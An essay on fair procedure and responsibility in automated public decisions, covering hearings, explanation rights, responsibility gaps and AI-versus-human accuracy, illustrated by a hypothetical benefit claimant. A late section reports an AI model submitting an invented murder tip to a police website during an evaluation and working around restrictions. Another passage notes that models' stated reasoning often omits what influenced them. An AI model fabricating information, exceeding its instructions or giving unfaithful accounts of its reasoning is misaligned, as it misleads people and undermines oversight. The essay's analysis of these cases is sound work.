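The councillors could keep the threshold at 0.65 and still treat Maria better by asking for her side before stopping her payment. She might tell the office that her landlord sold the building, and so prevent a mistake. A hearing has instrumental value when it makes decisions more accurate. Many people think it also has intrinsic value, because the office treats Maria as someone whose view of her own case counts. Suppose the office already holds a bank statement proving that she hid her wages, so that nothing she says could change the result. If the office should still hear her, accuracy cannot be the only reason for a hearing.

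### Hearings that change nothing

In 1974, the American legal philosopher Robert Summers complained that people judged legal procedures almost entirely by their results. His article, which later appeared in Polish as *Ocenianie i usprawnianie procedur prawnych* (Summers, 2021), argued for "process values", standards that make a procedure good or bad whatever results it produces. These include participation, fairness and respect for dignity. If a housing office secretly read claimants' private messages, its procedure would be bad even if it made hardly any mistakes. Summers also counted finishing on time as a process value, which can conflict with giving everyone a full hearing.

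In 1977 the legal scholar Frank Michelman described two things people can want from a hearing besides a good outcome. One, in a passage Huq quotes, is "the individual's being told why the agent is treating him unfavorably". The other is having a part in the decision. The two depend on each other. If the office invited Maria's comments and then refused her without giving reasons, she could not tell whether anyone had considered her comments.

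The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the Supreme Court in 1976 for treating accuracy as the only purpose of procedural safeguards. In 1981 he looked for a "dignitary theory" of process, which would judge a procedure partly by how it affects the people who go through it. He wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth".

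Self-worth is an uncertain basis for the theory, because some people hate hearings. A shy claimant may feel worse after defending herself to three officials than after reading a letter. If only her feelings mattered, the office could skip her hearing or offer a friendly chat instead. P. F. Strawson's participant attitude is a more convincing basis, because an accusation calls for a reply even if the bank statement proves that Maria hid her wages. She might say that she was paying for her daughter's medicine, or that she is sorry. The argument is much weaker for decisions that involve no accusation, such as a yearly change in benefit rates.

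The legal scholar Lawrence Solum defends participation on similar lines in *Procedural Justice* (2004). He notes that courts and academics had come to judge procedure by its costs and benefits, yet people still protested when the state took someone's liberty or property without giving that person a meaningful chance to take part. He argues that neither accuracy nor cost fully explains the right to participate. Huq is unpersuaded, but admits that he may have no complete answer to a related claim by the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if it treats them as responsible participants.

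### What people can do with reasons

*Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil*, an encyclopedia entry on the American constitution, sums up the standards for fair procedure as "reason, voice, and dignity". Voice is of little use without reasons, because people cannot answer an accusation if they do not know what it is.

Rubel, Castro and Pham compare two cases of tenant screening in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused housing assistance after a screening company attributed to her the drug charges of a Catherine Taylor in Illinois and charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida. Once she learned this, she knew what she had to disprove. In the second case, Carmen Arroyo wanted to bring home her son Mikhail, whom an accident had left unable to speak, walk or care for himself. A program called CrimSAFE reported to her building's manager that Mikhail's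 record disqualified him, but did not show what was in it. He had no convictions. Although a human made the final decision, the manager did not know what Mikhail had supposedly done and had no reason to give Arroyo for turning him down.

Rubel and colleagues argue that such secrecy harms people in two ways. It limits their practical agency, their ability to act effectively on their values. Arroyo, for example, could not contest a charge that nobody would describe. It also limits their cognitive agency, their ability to form beliefs and attitudes by assessing reasons. Arroyo had a claim to understand what was happening to her family even if she could do nothing about it, though other considerations can outweigh such a claim.

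In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to be capable of "informed self-advocacy", which includes influencing the rules they live under, planning their lives around those rules and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. This matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that have power over them. She holds that people have a right to explanation if opacity threatens this important interest, explanations are necessary to protect it, and the burden is tolerable.

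Vredenburgh thinks people are owed only some kinds of explanation. An intentional explanation gives the decision-maker's motives, such as a caseworker's distrust of people who move often. A causal explanation shows Maria what she could do differently, for instance that claimants who report a move within a week rarely lose their benefit. A normative explanation gives the rule and the reasons that justify applying it to her. Vredenburgh thinks people need causal explanations to plan and normative ones to contest decisions, but usually don't need intentional ones.

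Her example is an Australian program that sent out notices of welfare debt. It spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers were wrongly accused of earning too much in months when they had earned little. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their notices without learning how the program had handled their own file.

People may also need help to use an explanation. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was applying for low-skilled jobs when a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. He could file a discrimination complaint because his father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free experts, a role that caseworkers once filled for welfare claimants in Indiana. After the state automated its system, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" had nobody to ask which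 form they had forgotten to sign. Her argument does not require the decision-maker to be human. She would let AI systems act as the experts in some cases, but she wants humans available for appeals.

Cordasco and Véliz objected in 2026 that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful only if it is true and people can check it. But for some decisions, nobody can list the criteria in advance, and having to explain the decision fully would make it worse. They think people are sometimes owed such explanations anyway, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Their objection is strongest for an employer who is still discovering what makes a good salesperson, and weak in Maria's case, since the law already lists the conditions for housing benefit. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in their 2025 paper, *No right to an explanation*. According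 to MINT Research's summary, they regard a general right as often unnecessary, unworkable or badly aimed.

The law professor Margot Kaminski argues that explanations might matter even when they don't improve decisions. Her *Binary Governance* (2019) divides the reasons for regulating algorithms into three groups. Instrumental reasons concern errors and bias, dignitary reasons concern respect for people as free human beings, and justificatory reasons concern whether a system decides on legitimate grounds. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, imagines a lender that collects applicants' music playlists. If playlists predicted repayment perfectly, the lender would make no errors, but a rejected applicant could still ask why her taste in music should count. Kaminski thinks that regulators and companies can find most errors by examining whole systems, but that only individual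 rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory concerns. She therefore recommends combining individual rights with oversight of whole systems.

### How much human decision-makers listen and explain

Huq doubts that any of these arguments leads to a right to a human decision. He first considers the argument that participation is valuable for its own sake. American law would be most likely to protect this in criminal trials, where defendants may represent themselves even if they do it badly. Yet most defendants let a lawyer speak for them, and those who speak for themselves must follow formal rules. Huq concludes that the law protects a defendant's choice of speaker more than any interest in taking part personally. He may be right, but this does not make hearings less valuable, because a defendant whose lawyer presents his case has still had a hearing. Maria might also prefer to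 send an adviser who knows the regulations.

Huq also points out that people constantly make official decisions without a hearing or much explanation. Police officers stop people in the street, judges reject objections during trials, and the Supreme Court turns cases away. A legislature can end a benefit for thousands of families without asking any of them. He argues that a state that had to give full reasons for everything could not function. This is a good objection to a right to reasons for every decision, but not to a right to reasons for a grave accusation. He answers the narrower claim by saying that automated decisions do have reasons, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. But those are reasons for having the program, and they do not explain why two changes of address are good enough evidence against Maria.

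A hearing can also bring out facts that only the person concerned knows. Huq has several replies to this argument for hearings. He expects appeals to depend more on people's money or education than on the strength of their case. He also expects some people to lie, and officials to have trouble telling them from honest claimants. Where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, he adds, facts outside that list make no difference. If a program ignores something important, he thinks it is better to fix the program for everyone than to correct one case at a time.

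The point about who appeals is serious, but it is also a reason to question every claimant before stopping a payment, instead of waiting for the confident ones to complain. Hearings are still useful when the rules are fixed, because the record may be wrong, as Taylor's was. Designers can add "landlord sold the building" to the program only after someone like Maria has told them that it matters, and a better program next year will not help her pay this month's rent.

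Huq also argues that the hope of mercy can't justify the right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But people can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it.

His strongest objection is that human minds are opaque too. Scientists have no generally accepted theory of how thought arises in the brain, and people often cannot explain how they reached a decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Engineers can at least change a program's inputs one at a time and see how the output changes.

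A caseworker's reasons can be useful even if they do not describe her actual thinking. Huq cites Frederick Schauer's idea that giving reasons is a form of commitment. If the caseworker writes in a letter that she stopped Maria's benefit because there was no proof of the sale, she is under pressure to restore it when Maria brings the proof, and to treat the next claimant the same way. If she refuses, Maria can show the letter to a court.

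### Experiments on fair procedure

Psychologists have tested whether people value being heard even when it cannot change the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Some students gave their opinion before he set it, some only after he had announced the final target, and some not at all. Those who spoke after the announcement rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did. Those who spoke before the target was set rated it fairest, so influence mattered too. Huq notes that the psychologist Tom Tyler linked fair treatment by officials to later obedience to the law, though a 2017 review challenged the evidence.

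In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues tested four ways of explaining automated decisions, including decisions on loans, insurance and promotion: how much each factor counted, what change would have altered the result, how a similar past case had turned out, or how people in the same categories had fared. In a laboratory study, 19 people discussed the decisions aloud, and some objected that the program reduced a human being to a percentage. In an online study of 325 people, each of whom saw only one style of explanation, the style made no clear difference to how fair they found the decision. When 65 others compared several styles, they liked the similar past case least. Someone whose benefit had stopped would probably also dislike a letter explaining that a stranger with a similar record had cheated.

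Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia published a more direct test of hearings in 2022. They asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge, and varied whether the judge held a hearing and whether people could interpret the decision. With everything else equal, participants found the human fairer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision narrowed the gap, and participants rated an AI judge that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. They preferred humans mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether an AI would let people speak or would understand their point of view mattered less, which counts somewhat against the idea that the public shares Mashaw's theory.

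In a 2023 study of loan decisions with 267 participants, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested the separate effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect.

Newer systems can also be good at seeming to listen. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported that people who had described a personal difficulty felt more heard after reading an AI's reply than after reading a human's. They felt less heard if they believed the reply came from an AI. An office could therefore make claimants feel more heard by hiding that an AI had answered them, but a claimant who felt heard only because of this deception would have a new reason to complain.

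### A hearing before a language model

Pasquale notes that early lenders relied on written accounts of people's circumstances. Scores largely replaced these accounts because a number is easier to compare than a story about why someone paid late. Language models make the stories practical again. Suppose that the housing office replaces its fraud score with a model that writes to Maria before it does anything else. The model asks why she moved twice, and she explains that her landlord sold the building. It asks for proof and then about her irregular earnings, which come from four cleaning jobs. Finally it stops her benefit anyway and sends her two pages of reasons. The case against this hearing would have to run as follows:

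1. Before an institution acts on a grave accusation, it owes the accused person a hearing and reasons.
2. She has had a hearing only if her answers could change the result.
3. She has received reasons only if the decision really rests on them.
4. Someone must also have considered her answers, and not merely processed them.
5. A language model cannot meet these conditions.

The office still owes Maria a hearing and reasons, whatever technology it uses, but programs can now respond to what she says. Wikibase Personal data's *Binary Governance* quotes Kaminski's example of a driver speeding to the hospital, where a human can see that a fact outside the rule matters. A language model can also identify such a fact as relevant.

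The office can measure how much Maria's answers affected the model's recommendation by running the model repeatedly with and without them. If it recommends stopping her benefit in 90 of 100 runs without her answers and 12 of 100 with them, they made a large difference. If the figures are 90 and 88, the hearing was a pretence, even if the letter quotes her. Nobody can test a caseworker this way, because a caseworker cannot forget what she has read. The office should also check that the model gives the same facts the same weight whether they are written in clumsy English or a lawyer's prose.

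Even with the good result, Maria's decision may come from one of the 12 runs that went against her, with a letter no more convincing than those from the other 88. The letter would give reasons for stopping her benefit, but it could not explain why she lost it when the same answers usually let her keep it.

A model's stated reasons also don't always include what influenced its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models questions that contained hints about the answer. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but nobody has a method that guarantees truthful reasons from newer models or from people. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment, for example, never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them.

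For Vredenburgh, the model's reasons might be good enough if the regulations and evidence in the letter justify the decision. She considers false explanations useless or harmful because people who rely on them change the wrong thing or contest the wrong point. If the decision went against Maria because of her foreign surname, no single letter would show it. The office would have to compare results across many claimants, a method also used in American discrimination law to detect employers who hide their motives, perhaps even from themselves. The worst arrangement would be to base the decision on the old score and have a language model write the letter, since the reasons would then have no connection with the result.

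It is harder to say whether anyone has considered Maria's answers. A defender of the model would say that it listens on the city's behalf just as well as an official does. It could be better than officials at spotting patterns across claims. If 400 claimants in one month reported that their landlord had sold their building, the model could alert the councillors to the pattern, while 40 caseworkers might each think they had seen a few odd cases.

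But if no human learns what Maria said, nobody who shares the city with her has considered her view, and having someone consider it was the point of a hearing even when it wouldn't change the outcome. How much she loses depends on the decision. Few people would mind if a model settled a dispute over a small overpayment after asking sensible questions, and many would prefer it to an official who never looked up from his screen. An accusation of fraud is different because, like a criminal sentence, it condemns her, so a person should believe the accusation before it is made.

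One solution is to let the model run the interview and leave the decision to a person. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends a similar division. It argues against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check outputs, but would allow AI in other roles even when the stakes are high. The model could question Maria, find the gaps in her file and set out both sides for an official, who would then reach her own decision and write the reasons.

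If the official gave her own reasons, she would also be committing herself to defending them. If Maria phones about the model's letter and the official can say only that the system wrote it, Maria has two pages of text that nobody at the office is prepared to defend.

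## What it takes for a human to be responsible for a decision

Nobody at the office will defend Maria's letter, but many people were involved in it. A minister allowed cities to stop payments based on a fraud score, the councillors chose the threshold, a company's engineers built the program, and a caseworker answers the phone. Whether any of them is responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

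### Kinds of responsibility

In 1968 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He claimed that the storm was responsible for the wreck. One court found him criminally responsible for his negligence, and another made him pay for the loss.

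Anything that helps to bring about an outcome, including a storm or a program, is causally responsible for it. A role, such as captain of a ship, gives someone duties before anything goes wrong. People are answerable for a decision if others can justifiably demand their reasons and they are able to give them. They deserve blame only if they did wrong without a good excuse. The law sometimes holds people liable even though they did nothing wrong, such as an employer whose driver runs someone over.

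A person often has some of these kinds of responsibility but not others. A caseworker who stops a benefit because of a forged bank statement has helped cause a wrong, and she should explain why she believed the statement. But she does not deserve blame if the forgery would have fooled anyone.

### The argument from human rights

In a series of articles on ethical AI, the law firm Fieldfisher bases the case for human control on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It cites the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman for the view that human dignity, as the foundation of justice, requires each person to be a free and responsible moral agent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

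1. Every person is a free moral agent, and so can be responsible for what he or she does.
2. People are responsible only for what they control.
3. Therefore people must keep ultimate control over decisions that affect others.

The conclusion does not follow, because someone who leaves a decision to a coin toss is still a free moral agent. The argument needs the further premise that people have a duty not to put serious decisions about others beyond anyone's control.

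Article 1 of the Declaration gives this premise only indirect support. It states that human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, have reason and conscience, and should treat one another "in a spirit of brotherhood", but it does not mention responsibility or control. People need reason and conscience to be responsible for anything, and brotherhood is a duty they owe each other. But a city might fulfil that duty with a computer program that pays every eligible family on time.

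Fieldfisher's conclusion also requires less than it seems to, because ultimate control includes the power to delegate a decision and to take it back. The councillors have this power because they can switch the program off tomorrow. The argument rules out a system that nobody can switch off, but not the one that stopped Maria's benefit.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in an argument that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, summarise. Its steps are:

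1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it deals with the world, in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict or control.
3. So when such a machine does harm, it is unfair to blame anyone.
4. Society must therefore either do without learning machines or accept harms for which nobody is to blame.

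Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong targets, and the commander did not pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

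The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher introduced the idea of a retribution gap in 2016. After a serious wrong, people want to see a wrongdoer punished. If a robot did the harm, there may be no human who deserves punishment, but people will still want to punish someone. Danaher worried that they would look for a scapegoat.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that all this concerns only one of four gaps. The table applies their four to Maria's office.

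| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a harm | An honest claimant loses her home, and everyone involved has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The caseworker has no idea why Maria scored 0.70 |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to justify their actions to citizens | The company refuses to tell the councillors how its program works |
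| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duties, or the ability and will to fulfil them | The engineers think that evictions are none of their business |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that these gaps can open even when machines do not learn. Large organisations have always had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute a little to a harm that it is hard to blame any of them. Software makes this worse by moving discretion from caseworkers, whom claimants can at least meet, to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist whom they cite, found private contractors unable or unwilling to explain failures in the systems that some states used to allocate welfare.

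Matthias's own argument does not excuse the people behind Maria's letter. Her office's program stopped learning before the office installed it, and the office knew that about 30 of every 100 people with her score would be honest. Not knowing which 30 does not excuse the office, just as not knowing whom he will hit does not excuse someone who throws stones into a crowd.

### Whether the gaps exist, and whether they matter

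Several philosophers deny that there is a gap or doubt that it matters. Johannes Himmelreich objected in 2019 that arguments like Sparrow's depend on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argued that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that people hold each other responsible in several ways, so even if nobody deserves blame, they can still demand reasons or insist that someone put things right. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when a gap is supposed to arise and why anyone should worry if it does.

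*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage. It argues that an AI system has no standing to be held to norms, so it cannot take any share of the responsibility away from its designers, deployers and operators. But this does not show that some human is responsible for whatever the system does, just as the fact that lightning cannot be responsible for anything does not show that some human is responsible whenever it strikes.

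A harm that is nobody's fault may also be acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and that society tolerates this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable, but object that nobody yet knows what reasonable care with AI requires. In Maria's case it is fairly clear that reasonable care would have included asking her for a bank statement.

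Some responsibility gaps might be worth having. Danaher argued in 2022 that machines could relieve people of tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may be distressed by the choice for life. Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2023 that there is some reason to welcome gaps even when the choice is neither tragic nor distressing, because it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing. When a program wrongly stops a payment, for example, no caseworker has committed that wrong.

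It is hard to see why Maria should accept this. The officials keep a clear record, while she loses her rent money and has nobody to confront. Munch and his colleagues claim only that the reason exists, not that it outweighs others. If officials could avoid blame by automating decisions they expect to get wrong, the city would have a bad reason to automate those decisions.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes two more precise concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Using these concepts would help in practice if it led people to ask who knows what about a system and who controls it, since an office can change both.

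*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that a well-run AI system leaves an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The paper considers AI agents, which carry out many steps without asking permission, and gives the example of a professor whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Checking each message would defeat the point of having an agent, so she sets out purposes, limits and reasons beforehand, and specifies when the agent must consult her. Later she inspects what it did and revises her instructions.

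Suppose a professor's AI agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, and she neither foresaw nor controlled this. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it, because her role required her to guard against such harms and she had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. She has to explain and justify her instructions even if she was not at fault, but she does not automatically deserve blame. Baum and colleagues also think nobody should deploy a system until someone can properly oversee it.

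This account of people's responsibility for the machines they use is convincing, but it leaves Danaher's retribution gap open, since someone who must give reasons for a decision may not deserve punishment for it. It also leaves open what happens when a machine has no owner or operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical case in which people come to trust a particular AI to settle disputes and keep relying on it after its owner has gone.

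Under strict answerability, the councillors in Maria's case would have to justify the program and its threshold, but not the conclusion that she had cheated, because none of them reached it.

### What handing over decisions does to officials

Susienka also argues that officials degrade themselves when they hand over grave decisions. She starts from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that a life worthy of human dignity is one in which people can develop their central abilities. Moral judgment is such an ability, and people keep it by using it. A judge who only reports a program's sentence has less reason to ask whether the punishment is proportionate. She concludes that people who regularly hand over such decisions let an important part of themselves waste away.

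She extends this from officials to citizens by drawing on a 1937 essay by the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that democracy needs "the participation of every mature human being" in forming the values by which people live together. Dewey thought participation was necessary for both the general welfare and each person's development, and that democracies weaken when people feel that their views make no difference and lose their sense of "effective responsibility". Susienka fears something similar could happen if AI systems work out people's preferences from their data and act for them. She cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suggests asking how people came to trust each other so little.

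Dewey was writing about people whom others had shut out. A judge who chooses to rely on a program has not been shut out, although her successors may never get the choice. The comparison fits the residents of Maria's city better. If the councillors can say only that the computer decides, residents at a public meeting about fraud checks have little to discuss. But if the councillors publish the threshold and explain how it harms honest claimants, automation could give residents more to argue about than they had when each caseworker followed her own hunches.

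The effect on officials is also uncertain. An overworked caseworker gets little practice in moral judgment. If a program handled the simple cases, she might have time for the difficult ones and become better at them. If her manager used the program to replace most of the staff, the city would lose their knowledge. Susienka gives no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

Even if officials lose something, their development is an odd reason to give Maria for a worse decision. Hospitals let trainees treat patients whom a senior doctor might treat better, but a senior doctor supervises, and the reason is that future patients will need experienced doctors. Susienka's argument is more persuasive when it appeals to a similar future need, since a city that wants to be able to correct its program, or do without it, needs people who can still decide a case.

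### Moral crumple zones

Keeping a human in place can also harm that person. The American anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb some of the force. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the human protects the system and the company that made it.

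One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. They did make mistakes, but other people had designed the control room that misled them.

In a passage that Susienka quotes, the legal scholar Karen Yeung warned in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe that this could happen to people who supervise automated decisions. She wrote that they might be reluctant to intervene, and that developers and organisations could then use them as scapegoats. Suppose Maria's city reacts to complaints by making a caseworker confirm every stop. The caseworker gets 300 cases a day, sees only the score, and has to write a report whenever she disagrees. When a newspaper finds an honest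 family on the street, the city dismisses her for confirming the stop in their case.

Her signature helped cause the harm, and preventing it was formally part of her job. But she could not have discovered the mistake in the minute and a half she had for each file, so most of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job. To be properly responsible for a decision, a person needs the relevant evidence, enough time and competence to assess it, and the power to decide otherwise without suffering for it. An official who lacks these may still deserve some blame for keeping quiet about it. Whether reviewers who have them catch many errors is a separate question.

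### Who answers for Maria's stopped benefit

Suppose Maria is one of the honest claimants and, as in her original case, no caseworker reviewed her file. The minister who let cities stop payments on a score alone did not know about her, but he knew, or should have asked, how many honest people would lose their money, and he could have required a hearing first. He must answer for the policy, and he deserves blame if he had no good reason for omitting the hearing. The councillors share that responsibility because they chose to use the program, which the law allowed but did not require, and they chose the threshold.

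The designer's share of the responsibility depends mainly on what she told the city. If she explained that 0.70 meant 30 honest people in every 100 and advised the office to send inspectors, she did much of what her role required, though she could also have refused to connect the score to the payment system. If she sold the program as a way to identify fraudsters, she deserves much more of the blame. Either way, she must be able to explain why changes of address count against people.

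The caseworker did not cause the stop and is not to blame for it. But once Maria phones, the caseworker has a duty to pass on what Maria tells her and to help if she can. If a court orders compensation, the city, not any of these people, will probably pay it.

So there are plenty of people to blame for the wrongful stop, but no one who can answer for the accusation that Maria cheated. The minister, the designer and the caseworker can each truthfully tell her that they never said she was a cheat. They could say the same if she had cheated, even though there would then be no wrongful stop to blame on anyone.

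An official would fill this gap if she decided the case herself, under the conditions that the caseworker with 300 files lacked. She might be wrong without deserving blame. The minister and the designer would still have to answer for the program, because her responsibility for the decision does not release them.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although it had seen nobody. The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

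No human chose the website, wrote the tip or decided to send it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Claude was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

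This comes closer to Matthias's argument than Maria's case does, because probably nobody at Anthropic predicted that the model would pose as a witness to a murder. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But complete control is too much to require, since Hart's captain was responsible for the loss of his ship even though he did not control the weather.

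People at Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of incident. A model that invents tasks on real websites and is allowed to submit forms will sooner or later send somebody invented information. Whoever wrote the instructions had thought about harmful actions but carelessly left out an obvious one, and the people who approved the test share the blame. It was not grave wrongdoing, though it would have been more serious if detectives had spent weeks on the tip.

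Fortune also reports that Anthropic attributed most of the incidents it disclosed that day to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation does not fit this case well, since the instructions had not restricted the use of forms. They had forbidden destructive submissions, and a false murder tip is arguably one, so the model may also have failed to follow its instructions. That possible failure matters to engineers who want to correct the model, but it does not reduce the company's responsibility.

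Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of the known cases as minimal and lists submitting a sensitive form among the things Claude should not have done. By publishing it, the company accounted publicly for its conduct, which is part of being answerable. The police still had reason to complain about the timing. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. Whatever the reason for the nine-day delay, humans knew about the tip and could have reported it sooner.

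Criminal law does not apply well to the tip. In Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who typed the same words could have faced prosecution, but no human at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so nobody had the knowledge that the offence requires. This gap in criminal liability seems tolerable here, because the city can demand better safeguards without sending anyone to prison.

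If detectives had believed the tip and questioned a man who matched the description, they would have had to explain why they trusted it, and Anthropic would have had to explain why it let a model use real websites. But the witness did not exist, so nobody could have told the man what the witness had seen.

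## The objection from accuracy

An official who decides a case herself can answer for it, but she may get it wrong more often than a program would. If so, requiring human decisions gives claimants someone to confront but causes more of them to wrongly lose their rent money. Several American legal scholars think the benefit doesn't justify the extra errors, and would replace the right to a human decision with a different right.

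### A right to a better decision

Huq points out that American courts, even in criminal cases, ask whether a procedure keeps the risk of error acceptably low over many cases. They do not promise anyone a correct decision. By that standard, Maria could not object to a program that made fewer mistakes than officials would, even if it made a mistake about her. Huq expects machine learning to wrongly accuse and wrongly clear fewer people than most human decision-makers on tasks that both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence defendants in which repeat offenders made up 20% of those released, a share that machine-led decisions could have cut to 10%. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, and its success rate fell sharply.

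Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Besides producing scores that match frequencies, the program must not have learned from flawed data, must perform as well as its industry normally expects, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Maria's score could match the recorded frequency of fraud and still fail this test, for instance if investigators had looked for fraud mainly among immigrants. She could then sue for a better program, which would also help everyone else it scores. Huq admits that someone still has to work out exactly what the test requires.

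Huq would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict or where the decision involves a moral judgment. The first limit rules out using programs to evaluate teachers if nobody can measure what a teacher contributes. Huq describes both limits as technical, so they may weaken as machines improve, unlike the objections from dignity and answerability.

Human decisions might also benefit society. They cost more, so a state that has to pay for them may use its powers less often. A judge who applies a rule may also notice that it needs changing. Huq replies that other institutions can provide these benefits more reliably than a right to a human decision, which individuals may or may not claim.

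The legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights*, arguing that people should be able to demand automation where it outperforms humans, and that the law should sometimes forbid humans to intervene. She complains that lawmakers list the failures of AI without asking how often people fail at the same task. She wants them to compare the two on performance, how many people each can serve, how well anyone can understand their decisions and trace their mistakes, how fast they improve, and liability. She gives the example of an aviation rule that keeps humans out: planes may fly as close as 1,000 feet above one another only if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

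The aviation rule works because everyone agrees on what the autopilot should do, and holding an altitude doesn't involve judging anyone. Lobel's example of criminal records is better. Many Americans could have an old conviction cleared but never apply, and she endorses Colleen Chien's proposal that the state clear such records automatically. A program that did this without a hearing would insult nobody, so defenders of human decisions have no reason to oppose it.

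Cary Coglianese, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Huq. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), he predicts that people may one day claim a right to machine decisions. He also argues that American administrative law can accommodate automation with little change. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could defend a program by showing that the agency had tested it. He adds that much of administrative law exists to control officials' discretion, which they can use very unevenly. Among the fifteen most active judges in one American office for disability claims, the strictest granted fewer than 10% of claims and the most generous more than 90%.

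The comparison with a thermometer suits some programs better than others. A thermometer's reading depends on how hot the food is, but Maria would have scored 0.70 whether or not she had cheated. Coglianese also accepts that people need more from government than accuracy. He suggests that courts might define a right to human empathy, so that people facing serious decisions could talk to someone who listens. But this would not have given Maria a hearing unless the listener could change the result.

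### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the judges' decisions with a program's forecasts, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained the program on some of these defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record but not their race, and tested it on others.

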